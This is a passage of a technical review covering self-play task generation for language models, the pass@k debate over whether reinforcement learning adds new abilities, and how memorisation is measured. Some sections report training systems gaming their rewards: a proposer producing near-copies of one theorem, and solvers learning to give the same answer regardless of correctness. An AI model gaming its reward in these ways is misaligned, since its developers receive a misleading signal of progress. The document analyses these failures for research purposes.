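PowerPlay accepts a task only if the current solver fails it, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for a task that the solver always fails. The difference comes from how each system changes its solver. PowerPlay searches for a modified solver that can do the new task, so it can start from complete failure. Absolute Zero's solver is a language model, and training mostly strengthens answers that the model already gives sometimes, so the model must succeed at least once.

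The pass-rate reward still prevents a proposer from stalling by repeatedly offering tasks the solver has already mastered, because these earn nothing. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching for information, relies on the same effect, with simple questions earning the proposer less as the solver improves. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver gets a new batch of questions every ten steps and its accuracy drops sharply each time, so the proposer is finding harder questions, at least by the system's own marking.

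However, a pass rate between zero and one is weaker evidence of novelty than PowerPlay requires. The solver can already do the task sometimes, and a few attempts give only a rough estimate of how often.

These systems, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, also usually don't retest earlier tasks before keeping a change, so they can lose old skills. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model lost 1.9 points on one coding test during Absolute Zero's training, even though its average score rose. Some systems mix old tasks into later training, which makes forgetting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

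Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, come closer to retention by storing skills as code. Their agents set themselves practice tasks with simulated robots, write control programs and save useful parts of the successful ones. The language model's weights don't change, so practising one skill can't overwrite another. However, the system periodically merges or rewrites similar skills and hides ones that keep failing, so retention isn't guaranteed.

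To choose a task, the system multiplies a novelty score by $4\bar r(1-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average past success rate of the skills that the task needs. The novelty score is higher for combinations of objects and skills that the robot has rarely tried. This estimates difficulty without attempting the task, but it could miss tasks that are hard only because their skills, though easy separately, are hard to combine.

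On two sets of held-out tasks, the full system beat a simpler robot agent by 20.6 and 17.0 percentage points. The full system has extra agents for planning and checking, so practice may not account for the whole gain. When Zhang and colleagues gave the learned skills to the simpler agent, its success rate in a different simulator rose by 8.9 points. This gain is smaller but is better evidence that the skills themselves are useful.

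### Optimisation problems and long tasks

OPT-Zero, which Jiang and colleagues built for optimisation problems, gets its answers from specialist software. The proposer writes a practical problem in words, its mathematical form, and a program that solves it. The software finds the optimum from the mathematical form. The solver sees only the words and has to reach the same optimum.

The system keeps only valid problems with a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. Half of the solver's training problems come from the hardest group, with pass rates of up to 25%. Discarding problems that the solver never solves also helps remove those whose words and mathematics describe different problems. The software can't detect such a mismatch, which would make a correct reading of the words look wrong every time.

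OPT-Zero rewards its proposer for problems with features such as constraints that share variables, and adjusts the target features to resemble those of problems that are currently moderately hard for the solver. Jiang and colleagues report that this worked better than rewarding the proposer directly for the pass rate.

The full OPT-Zero system scored 81.6% on average across six test collections. Without proposer training, it scored 75.1%, a drop of 6.5 points, compared with 1.4 points in Absolute Zero. One likely reason for the larger drop is that OPT-Zero's proposer has to write correct mathematics and code, so training it also gives it practice in the skills that the tests measure. Training the proposer alone gave 69.1%, compared with 59.9% for the standard Qwen3-8B model. The 6.5-point drop may therefore reflect lost practice as well as worse training problems.

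Long tasks are harder because a proposer often can't tell from the starting situation what is possible. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores a simulated environment, chooses a task and completes it before the solver tries. The system saves the final state, and the solver succeeds if it makes the same changes from the same starting point. The result of a new behaviour also became the goal in PowerPlay's window-moving experiment, but that result was an arbitrary pattern inside the network, whereas in *Explorer-Zero* it is a change in the simulated world, such as an object that has been moved.

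The proposer also saves intermediate states as subtasks. A solver that fails the whole task gets partial credit for the share of subtasks it completed. Without partial credit, all failed attempts would score the same, and the solver could not learn from a group in which every attempt fails. Suppose a task has three subtasks, and failed attempts are equally likely to complete none, one or two of them. The chance that eight failed attempts all get the same credit is then $3 \times (1/3)^8$, or about 1 in 2,200.

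The proposer's difficulty reward, $1 - |2\hat p - 1|$, has the same shape as R-Zero's, but $\hat p$ is now the share of attempts that reach the saved state. The proposer also gets small bonuses for each subtask and for using different kinds of action. Redundant subtasks earn no bonus, because the proposer might otherwise add them just to raise its reward. A larger share of the proposer's steps contributed to the final task when subtasks were included.

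Liu and colleagues tested three versions of the method on two sets of tasks:

| Version | ScienceWorld (simple science tasks) | AppWorld (everyday apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer writes the task without exploring | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Proposer completes the task first | 24.7% | 45.8% |
| Subtasks added | 42.9% | 59.7% |

The AppWorld results are for a model with 30 billion weights. Training the same model on tasks written by people gave a score of 62.7%, and training it on self-made tasks first raised that to 69.2%. Self-made tasks alone came close to human-written ones here, but combining the two worked best.

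### Rewarding what a task teaches

Two tasks can have the same pass rate even if only one of them trains a useful skill. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to tell such tasks apart by estimating how training on each one would affect performance on a chosen set of reference problems.

The method uses gradients. A gradient lists how much the model's loss, its error on a given solution, would change with a small change in each weight. Training takes a small step against the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient for the new task, $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient for the reference problems and $\eta$ is the size of the step, then training on the new task reduces the loss on the reference problems by approximately

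$$\eta \langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

where the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The total can be large just because $g$ is large, so *CompassPlay* rewards the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Only tasks with a pass rate between 0 and 1 are eligible.

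In the main experiment, a coding model wrote the same kinds of puzzle as in Absolute Zero. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which the proposer never saw and the solver never trained on.

| Training method | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient reward | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The first row comes from a single run and the others are averages of three. The coding gain over Absolute Zero's reward looks fairly reliable, because results varied by less than a point between runs. The mathematics gain of about 2.7 points is less certain, because the gradient method's results varied by about as much. Absolute Zero's reward gave no benefit over solver-only training in mathematics, which again suggests choosing tasks by pass rate adds little there.

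Computing the gradients increased the compute for a run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. With both methods limited to 69 GPU-hours, the gradient reward still scored higher, but by only 0.7 points in mathematics and 1.0 in coding. A more direct alternative, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on each group of new tasks and measures how much the copy improves. *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation of SOAR used 109 GPU-hours for only 20 steps and finished with much lower scores.

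### Ambiguous tasks and wrong answers

The answer to "How many days are there between Monday and Friday?" is three or four, depending on whether Friday counts. If a solver gives each answer in five of ten attempts, R-Zero assigns the question its maximum reward. More attempts would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't show that the question is unclear.

Running code doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a program prints heads or tails at random. Absolute Zero's check compares two runs, so it would accept the program half the time. A solver that guesses would then match the recorded output on about half its attempts, and the proposer would receive a reward of around 0.5. If the check compared ten runs, it would accept the program only once in 512 tries on average.

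Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how much such a check matters. Their solver predicted the output of programs written by the proposer. In some runs, the system admitted only programs that gave the same output twice, while in others it admitted every response it could read. They also compared rewarding the solver for matching the true output with rewarding it for agreeing with its other attempts. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always give one definite answer.

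| Solver's reward | Python, with check | Python, no check | Artificial language, with check | Artificial language, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the true output | 71% | under 1% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Agreeing with other attempts | 67% | under 1% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

Before training, the solver scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language. Even a reward for agreement led to learning when the check was in place, but every Python run without the check collapsed. The solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. In the runs that rewarded only true outputs, the training set filled with programs whose output depended on things like the random ordering of a set, so the solver had no stable answer to learn.

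Pu and colleagues conclude that admitting the right tasks matters more than reward design. The Python results support this strongly, but the proposer's reward was $1 - \bar r$ even when the pass rate was zero, so impossible tasks received the highest reward. This may have made collapse more likely than it would be with Absolute Zero's formula. In the artificial language, a reward for true outputs prevented collapse without any check.

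Admitting even a small share of the programs that should have failed the check affected the solver in ways that an overall score could hide. When the system admitted 5% of them, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44 during training. At 40%, the solver's performance collapsed on the task it was practising, while its average over a wider mix of tests was still near its original level.

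R-Zero's filter also removes some unclear questions, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed. Without the filter, the average score fell from 31.2% to 26.7% on general reasoning tests and from 49.1% to 47.4% in mathematics. But the filter keeps the Monday-to-Friday question, because its answers are evenly split. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) has several versions of the solver answer each question and adds a reward when they disagree. This can reveal questions that separate stronger solvers from weaker ones, though an ambiguous question could also make the versions disagree.

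Another remedy is to give the system some human examples. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* used a small set of them to guide the proposer and to help train the solver. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 3.0 points higher with this method than with R-Zero.

### Repetition and useless novelty

A proposer that finds one rewarding question can keep earning reward by rewriting it with different numbers. To discourage this, R-Zero groups questions with similar wording and reduces the reward in proportion to the size of the group. Removing this penalty lowered the mathematics average from 49.1% to 45.8%, a bigger drop than removing the filter caused. However, the penalty only compares questions within one batch, so the Challenger can still repeat questions from earlier batches.

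Absolute Zero shows the proposer a few earlier puzzles and prompts it to write something different. Using a fixed prompt lowered the overall average from 46.8% to 43.8%. OPT-Zero stores past problems for the proposer's prompts and the solver's training, and limits how many can share the same structure, such as the number of variables and constraints. Removing the store lowered its average from 81.6% to 72.9%, a larger drop than removing proposer training caused.

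The gradient reward produced the clearest case of repetition. In a second experiment, *CompassPlay* applied it to theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proposer saw a theorem the solver had already proved and had to write a related one, with the first theorem's proof as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to copy it. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies of the original, many differing only in variable names. The solver didn't pass these tasks on every attempt, so the limits on the pass rate didn't exclude them.

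Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original kept the copy rate below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. With that change, the system took 93 rounds to prove as many target theorems as it had proved in 150 rounds with a reward of $1-\bar r$, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. By round 150 the totals were almost equal, at 2,031 of the 3,323 theorems with the change and 2,010 with $1-\bar r$. Each result comes from a single run.

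A task needs more than different wording to be useful. Compared with the $1-\bar r$ reward, rewarding the proposer only for novelty led the solver to prove about eight fewer theorems on average, the gradient reward alone led to about three more, and the two together led to about fourteen more. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises a similar objection to R-Zero's reward when the aim is to teach a model to use image tools. A question can confuse the solver without requiring a tool, so the solver can practise on many such questions without getting better at using tools.

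## Whether training adds solvable tasks or makes existing solutions more frequent

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both raised their models' average scores. The models may have learned to solve problems they could not solve before, or they may succeed more often on problems they already solved occasionally. A tester can distinguish between these by giving the original model the same problems many times and checking whether it ever solves them.

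Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about what this test shows about reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the method Absolute Zero uses to train its solver. The model before this training is usually called the base model.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If the model's pass rate on the problem is $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Testers don't know $p$, only that $c$ of their $n$ attempts succeeded, and putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives an answer that is too low on average. In 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues used an estimator without this bias to test models that write code:

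$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and the numerator is the number of those picks that contain only failures. With one success in ten attempts, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 126 of them leave out the success, so pass@5 is 0.5. The simpler formula with a pass rate of 10% gives 0.41. A test's overall pass@k is the average over its problems.

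Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each on 5% of its attempts. Training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) calls training "sharpening" when it raises pass@1 but does little for pass@k at large $k$, or lowers it, and "expansion" when it raises both.

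### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The six test collections ranged from school word problems to AIME24, which has 30 problems from a US competition for strong high-school students.

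The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva collection, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts per problem. On AIME24, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

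Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and measured it as training went on:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

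They infer that this kind of training makes existing solutions easier to find but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. However, the loss of solvable problems is less consistent than the gain on single attempts. In their comparison of six training algorithms, which used the step-150 results for GRPO, pass@256 on the held-out problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three algorithms finished slightly above the base model. After a short run, the share of solvable problems had barely changed, while single-attempt success had more than doubled. That share clearly declined later, when most of the gain on the training problems no longer carried over to held-out ones.

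The limit doesn't apply to every kind of training. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every $k$. A model that learns only from its own attempts has no stronger model to supply solutions.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) later found the same crossing. Training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

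### Gains hidden inside a falling total

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the decline on continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 is already so close to 1 that training can't noticeably raise it. More training still makes the model favour a narrower set of answers and produce rare correct ones less often. In a run of 20 passes through the training problems, the last 15 raised pass@1 on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

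They then followed the problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Chance accounts for some movement in both directions, since a model with a pass rate of 0.3% fails 256 times in a row 46% of the time. Even so, a lower total doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model did not, as well as the final score.

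In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems that it had just failed eight times out of eight. GRPO does not train the model on a problem when all eight attempts fail, but here each wrong answer received a fixed penalty, which made the model less likely to repeat it. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase the number of problems a model solves within 256 attempts, although all of it comes from models with about 7 billion weights and a single set of training problems.

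### Trained models that stay ahead

The result also depends on the subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models on Guru, their collection of 92,000 problems from six fields. On AIME24, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at $k=64$, but the 32-billion-weight base model did not at any $k$ they tested. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues, for example, who lives in which house, both trained models solved more than their base models could.

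Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had seen plenty of mathematics but few such puzzles, so training on the puzzles had to teach more and could draw less on what the models already knew. Their other experiments fit this explanation. Training in other fields improved the models' mathematics, but their logic scores improved little without training on logic problems.

The result also depends on the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning on an early version of a model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. The paper's hypothesis is that those solutions had left little for the model to discover.

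Results for agents that act over many turns differ from those for models that write one answer. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights to cross a grid with hazards, revise programs, call software tools and query databases. The trained models stayed ahead as $k$ rose to 128.

The trained models' individual actions were no better on average. When Zhu and colleagues put the smaller model and its base version in identical situations, the trained model chose the better action in 47% of the programming situations and 43% of the grid ones. After a deliberately introduced error, these figures rose to 67% and 66%. The trained model's advantage came mostly from recovering after mistakes and from the later stages of a task.

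On long tasks, a modest improvement of this kind can have a large effect on pass@k. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the base model has a 30% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each one. It finishes about one attempt in 1,250, so it has only a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. If training reduces the chance of a mistake at each step to 10%, the model finishes 12% of its attempts and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 128. The task looks newly solvable, although the base model could already do every step.

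The trained model's lead over its base model also depends on how many turns the agent gets. With all ten turns and eight attempts per programming task, the larger trained model solved 66.5% of the tasks and its base model 56.8%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved 31.5% and the base model 42.8%.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) report in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that training expanded the set of questions a model could solve when those questions needed two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 and the base model 77. Five were solved only by the trained model and one only by the base model. This is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time if each of those six questions were equally likely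 to be solved by either model alone. On 100 mathematics problems that weren't part of the training, each model solved three that the other missed.

The strongest evidence for expansion comes from Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*. They trained a model with 27 billion weights to write formal specifications, which state exactly what inputs a program accepts and what outputs are correct. The model first learned from worked examples and then from reinforcement learning. They gave both versions up to 256 attempts at each of 300 held-out problems:

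| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both versions solved it | 256 |
| Only the version after reinforcement learning solved it | 33 |
| Only the version before reinforcement learning solved it | 1 |
| Neither solved it | 10 |

Pass@256 rose from 85.7% before reinforcement learning to 96.3% after it. Chance can't plausibly explain a split of 33 to 1. Guessing is also unlikely to explain it, because each specification had to compile, pass tests and satisfy AI judges. Experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90.

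The comparison is with the model trained on worked examples, not the original base model. That earlier model was also catching up, with the gap shrinking from 13.0 points at $k=128$ to 10.6 at $k=256$. Doubling its attempts from 128 to 256 added 2.7 points, compared with 4.3 for the previous doubling. If each further doubling added two-thirds as much as the one before, its score would level off at about 91% and never catch up, but this extrapolates from very few data points.

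The reward may help explain why Wang and colleagues found so many new solutions. They gave failed attempts partial credit according to how far each got through the checks. Like the subtasks in *Explorer-Zero*, this let the model learn from groups of attempts with no successes. About 37% of the groups for writing specifications had no successes, and 88% of those still contained attempts with different scores.

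### Guesses and scoring

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k on short answers, but they don't account for the main finding. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the right one within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024, the number Yue and colleagues used on AIME24. They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved on less than 5% of its attempts. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such school word problems. On AIME24 it did so for five of six, after they had removed problems that were easy to guess and set aside one unclear case. The pass@k curves also crossed on programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing.

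Scoring rules can also distort pass@1. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher when the checker accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response. Some of the usual gain from training therefore comes from the model learning to put its answer where the checker reads it.

Pass@k also depends on how randomly a model's answers are sampled. Cheng and colleagues recovered some of the pass@k a trained model had lost at large $k$ by making its answers more varied, and they advise caution in treating pass@k as a limit on what a model can do. Yue and colleagues tried a similar adjustment, but their trained model still fell behind the base model.

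### Possible and usable solutions

A solution that turns up once in a hundred attempts is useful only if the user can identify it. A model with a 1% pass rate has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If a program's tests or a proof checker can pick out a correct answer, the user can run all 256 attempts and keep one that passes. Without a checker, the user can't tell the expected two or three correct answers from the more than 250 wrong ones. A majority vote, the method R-Zero uses to mark its own questions, would probably choose a wrong one.

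Raising that pass rate to 60% makes the problem solvable for someone who asks only a few times and has no checker. The rare solutions that training removes may matter more to a user who has one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* points out that repeated attempts and search help most on rarely solved problems. Training can therefore make a model more useful to ordinary users but less useful in a search system.

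### How many attempts make a problem new

Large values of $k$ take a lot of compute. Testing one model with 1,024 attempts at each of AIME24's 30 problems requires 30,720 attempts. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, so the full test could use about 500 million tokens.

Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. But a model that can choose any token at each step gives every possible answer some probability, so it would eventually produce any answer that fits within its length limit. Under this definition, training could never add a solvable problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to run in practice.

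Whether a solution counts as new therefore depends on the number of attempts. Suppose training raises the pass rate on a problem from 0.1% to 50%. The base model's chance of solving it at least once is:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 6% |
| 256 | 23% |
| 1,024 | 64% |
| 4,096 | 98% |

Two testers can describe the same change in a model differently, depending on how many attempts they allow. One who stops at 64 will probably report a new ability, while one who continues to 4,096 will almost certainly report that training made an existing solution more frequent.

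### What each side can claim

Yue and colleagues have good evidence that, in familiar subjects such as mathematics, large gains in single-attempt success (pass@1) can come almost entirely from solutions the base model already produced. Anyone who reports only pass@1 can't rule this out. The evidence doesn't establish a general limit on reinforcement learning, because experiments with other subjects, rewards and starting models have given different results.

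The specification results make it hard to dispute their critics' claim that some trained models solve problems their predecessors fail hundreds of times. But the evidence doesn't show that the predecessors had no chance of success, or that the trained models use new basic skills. Zhai and colleagues themselves attribute their gains to a shift towards strategies the base model already had.

Schmidhuber's definition of a task includes the limits on an attempt, so solving a problem in one attempt is a different task from solving it in 256. This resolves part of the disagreement, because sharpening adds solvable tasks under this definition. Over its 450 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B gained many one-attempt tasks but lost some 256-attempt tasks, so it would have failed a retention check that covered the lost tasks.

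## What counts as memorisation and how it is measured

A pass rate measures how often a solver succeeds, but not whether it worked out its answers or memorised them. Researchers measure memorisation in three main ways, which can give opposite results for the same sentence.

### Three definitions and a telephone number

The simplest method is to give a model the start of a training text and see whether it produces the rest. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string $s$ extractable if some prefix $p$ comes just before it in the training data $D$, and the model $f$ continues $p$ with exactly $s$ when it always picks the most likely next token:

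$$p\,\|\,s \in D \quad\text{and}\quad f(p) = s$$

In their example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes the first four words with the number.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compare models that had an item in their training data with models that didn't:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

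Here $S$ is a random part of the data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is that model's performance on $x$. A score near zero means models do about as well on $x$ when it is left out of the training data.

The third definition uses compression. A model that gives a text the probability $p(x)$ can encode it in $\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$ bits, so text that it predicts well takes fewer bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, separate what a model knows about its particular dataset from what it knows about the process that produced the data. In its simplest form, the memorised part is

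$$\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that general regularities alone would justify. A different compression test, which Gan and colleagues describe in their survey, counts a text as memorised if a prompt much shorter than the text makes the model produce it.

If general regularities make every seven-digit telephone number equally likely, encoding one takes $\log_2 10^7$, or 23.3 bits. The table applies all three definitions to this example, where $M$ is the probability that a model assigns to the number.

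| Copies in the training data | Probability the model gives the number | Verbatim | Counterfactual | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page | 90% | Yes | 0.90 | 23.1 bits |
| 1,000 pages | 90% | Yes | About 0 | 23.1 bits |
| One page | 1%, with another number more likely | No | 0.01 | 16.6 bits |

The counterfactual score is zero in the second row because removing one page leaves 999 others. Removing all 1,000 would raise it to 0.90. In the third row, the model has learned a lot about the number, since 1% is 100,000 times the chance of guessing it, but the verbatim test doesn't detect this.

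Verbatim tests can also count text that a model could complete without memorising it, such as a list of consecutive numbers. To estimate how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues took test sequences from the training data of GPT-Neo models and also gave them to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of the GPT-Neo model's completions therefore depended on its training data, although the sample deliberately included many heavily duplicated texts.

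The same tests can miss memorised text if the prefix is too short. The largest model reproduced 33% of the sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) keeps the prefix the same and places related or unrelated text before it to find out which sequences a model can still reproduce.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 small language models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. For any given document, about 100 models had trained on it and 300 had not, and its memorisation score compares how well the two groups predict it. An announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, while a stock-market report built from a common template scored 0.04. Among documents with near copies, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose, whereas models reproduce text verbatim more often when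 it is repeated.

### Networks that fitted random labels

An experiment with random labels changed how researchers thought about memorisation. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image networks on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fall into ten categories, using either the true labels or random ones. With the true labels, the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on its training images and 85.8% on test images. With random labels, it still reached 100% in training but scored 9.8% on the test, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

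Networks of the same size, trained the same way, had a generalisation gap of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A measure of what the network is able to fit has the same value in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The description-length bound can differ. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so ten-way random labels contain about 166,000 bits, and describing a solver that reproduces them all takes roughly that many.

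Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, didn't explain the difference either. Inception generalised fairly well without two such techniques, with a test accuracy of 85.8% compared with 89.1% when they were on. It also fitted the random labels with one of them, weight decay, switched on.

The expected generalisation gap equals the average memorisation score of the training examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines the memorisation of a label as the chance that a model predicts it after training on all the data, minus the chance after training on the same data without that example. Averaged over all examples, the first chance is the training accuracy and the second is, in expectation, the accuracy on new examples. The gap is about 0.90 for Inception with random labels and 0.14 with true ones.

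Later work has kept the main conclusion. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the experiment rules out even the idea that training effectively restricts these networks to a simple family of solvers. However, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images, which can help or hurt when they later train on another task.

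### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

Networks trained on real data also tend to fit odd and mislabelled examples, and Feldman argues that good accuracy may require this. Suppose a collection of 50,000 photographs includes one of an unusual bird, and nothing else in the collection helps to identify it. Storing its label will help with later photographs if such birds appear in one photograph in 50,000, but will make almost no difference if they appear in one in five million. A single photograph doesn't show how common the birds are, so a learner that stores the useful labels has to store some useless ones too.

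Feldman considers a dataset of 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of item. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind in the dataset. A learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% when there are ten categories.

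The argument assumes that the label is probably right and that the learner can't infer it from other examples. If someone mislabels a photograph of a common bird, the other photographs of that bird show the correct label, and storing the wrong one can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

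*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory by training 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet, each containing 70% of the images. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. This shows that memorised images are useful, but the difference is small.

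They also looked for memorised training images that made a network much more likely to recognise a particular test image. They found such training images for 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and in 1,298 of these cases only one training image had such a large effect. In most of the pairs, the training image and the test image looked alike. This is stronger evidence for Feldman's explanation, though at the thresholds they chose, it covers only a small part of the test set.

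Devansh Arpit and colleagues had earlier concluded that learning doesn't need memorisation, because regularisation made networks worse at fitting random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. Feldman and Zhang reply that those networks still memorised many random labels and fitted nearly all the real training data. The experiment therefore shows only that networks can learn with less memorisation.

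Memorising training examples can also help a model with cases unlike any of them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that memorising rare features can help a linear model handle combinations of them that it has never seen. Experiments with simple neural networks gave similar results, although the benefit depended on the network's design.

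### Grokking and the order of learning

A network can also replace stored answers with a general method. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of operations similar to clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Each network was given some of the entries in a table and had to predict the rest. In some runs, the network learned the training entries while doing no better than chance on the others, and got the others right only after much more training. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking.

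The network answers the training entries correctly throughout this change, so a tester can't detect the change from those answers alone. The counterfactual score is high early on, because the network would get an entry wrong if that entry had been left out of training. The score falls to about zero once the network has learned the general method, because it would then get the entry right even without training on it.

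Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. They attribute it to the overall size of the network's weights. Large weights can fit the training data, but only a middle range of sizes also gives low error on new data, so a network that starts with large weights may take a long time to generalise. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in simpler methods, including linear regression.

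Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, describe grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long networks of different sizes took to fit random labels and how long they took to learn modular division, a form of clock arithmetic. Small networks generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training entries. Larger networks memorised faster, and grokking became consistent at roughly the size where memorising began to take less time than generalising. Song and Ye used results on tables based on primes up to 139 to predict that no size of network would grok every time for primes above about 168. When they tested the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried grokked in all ten runs.

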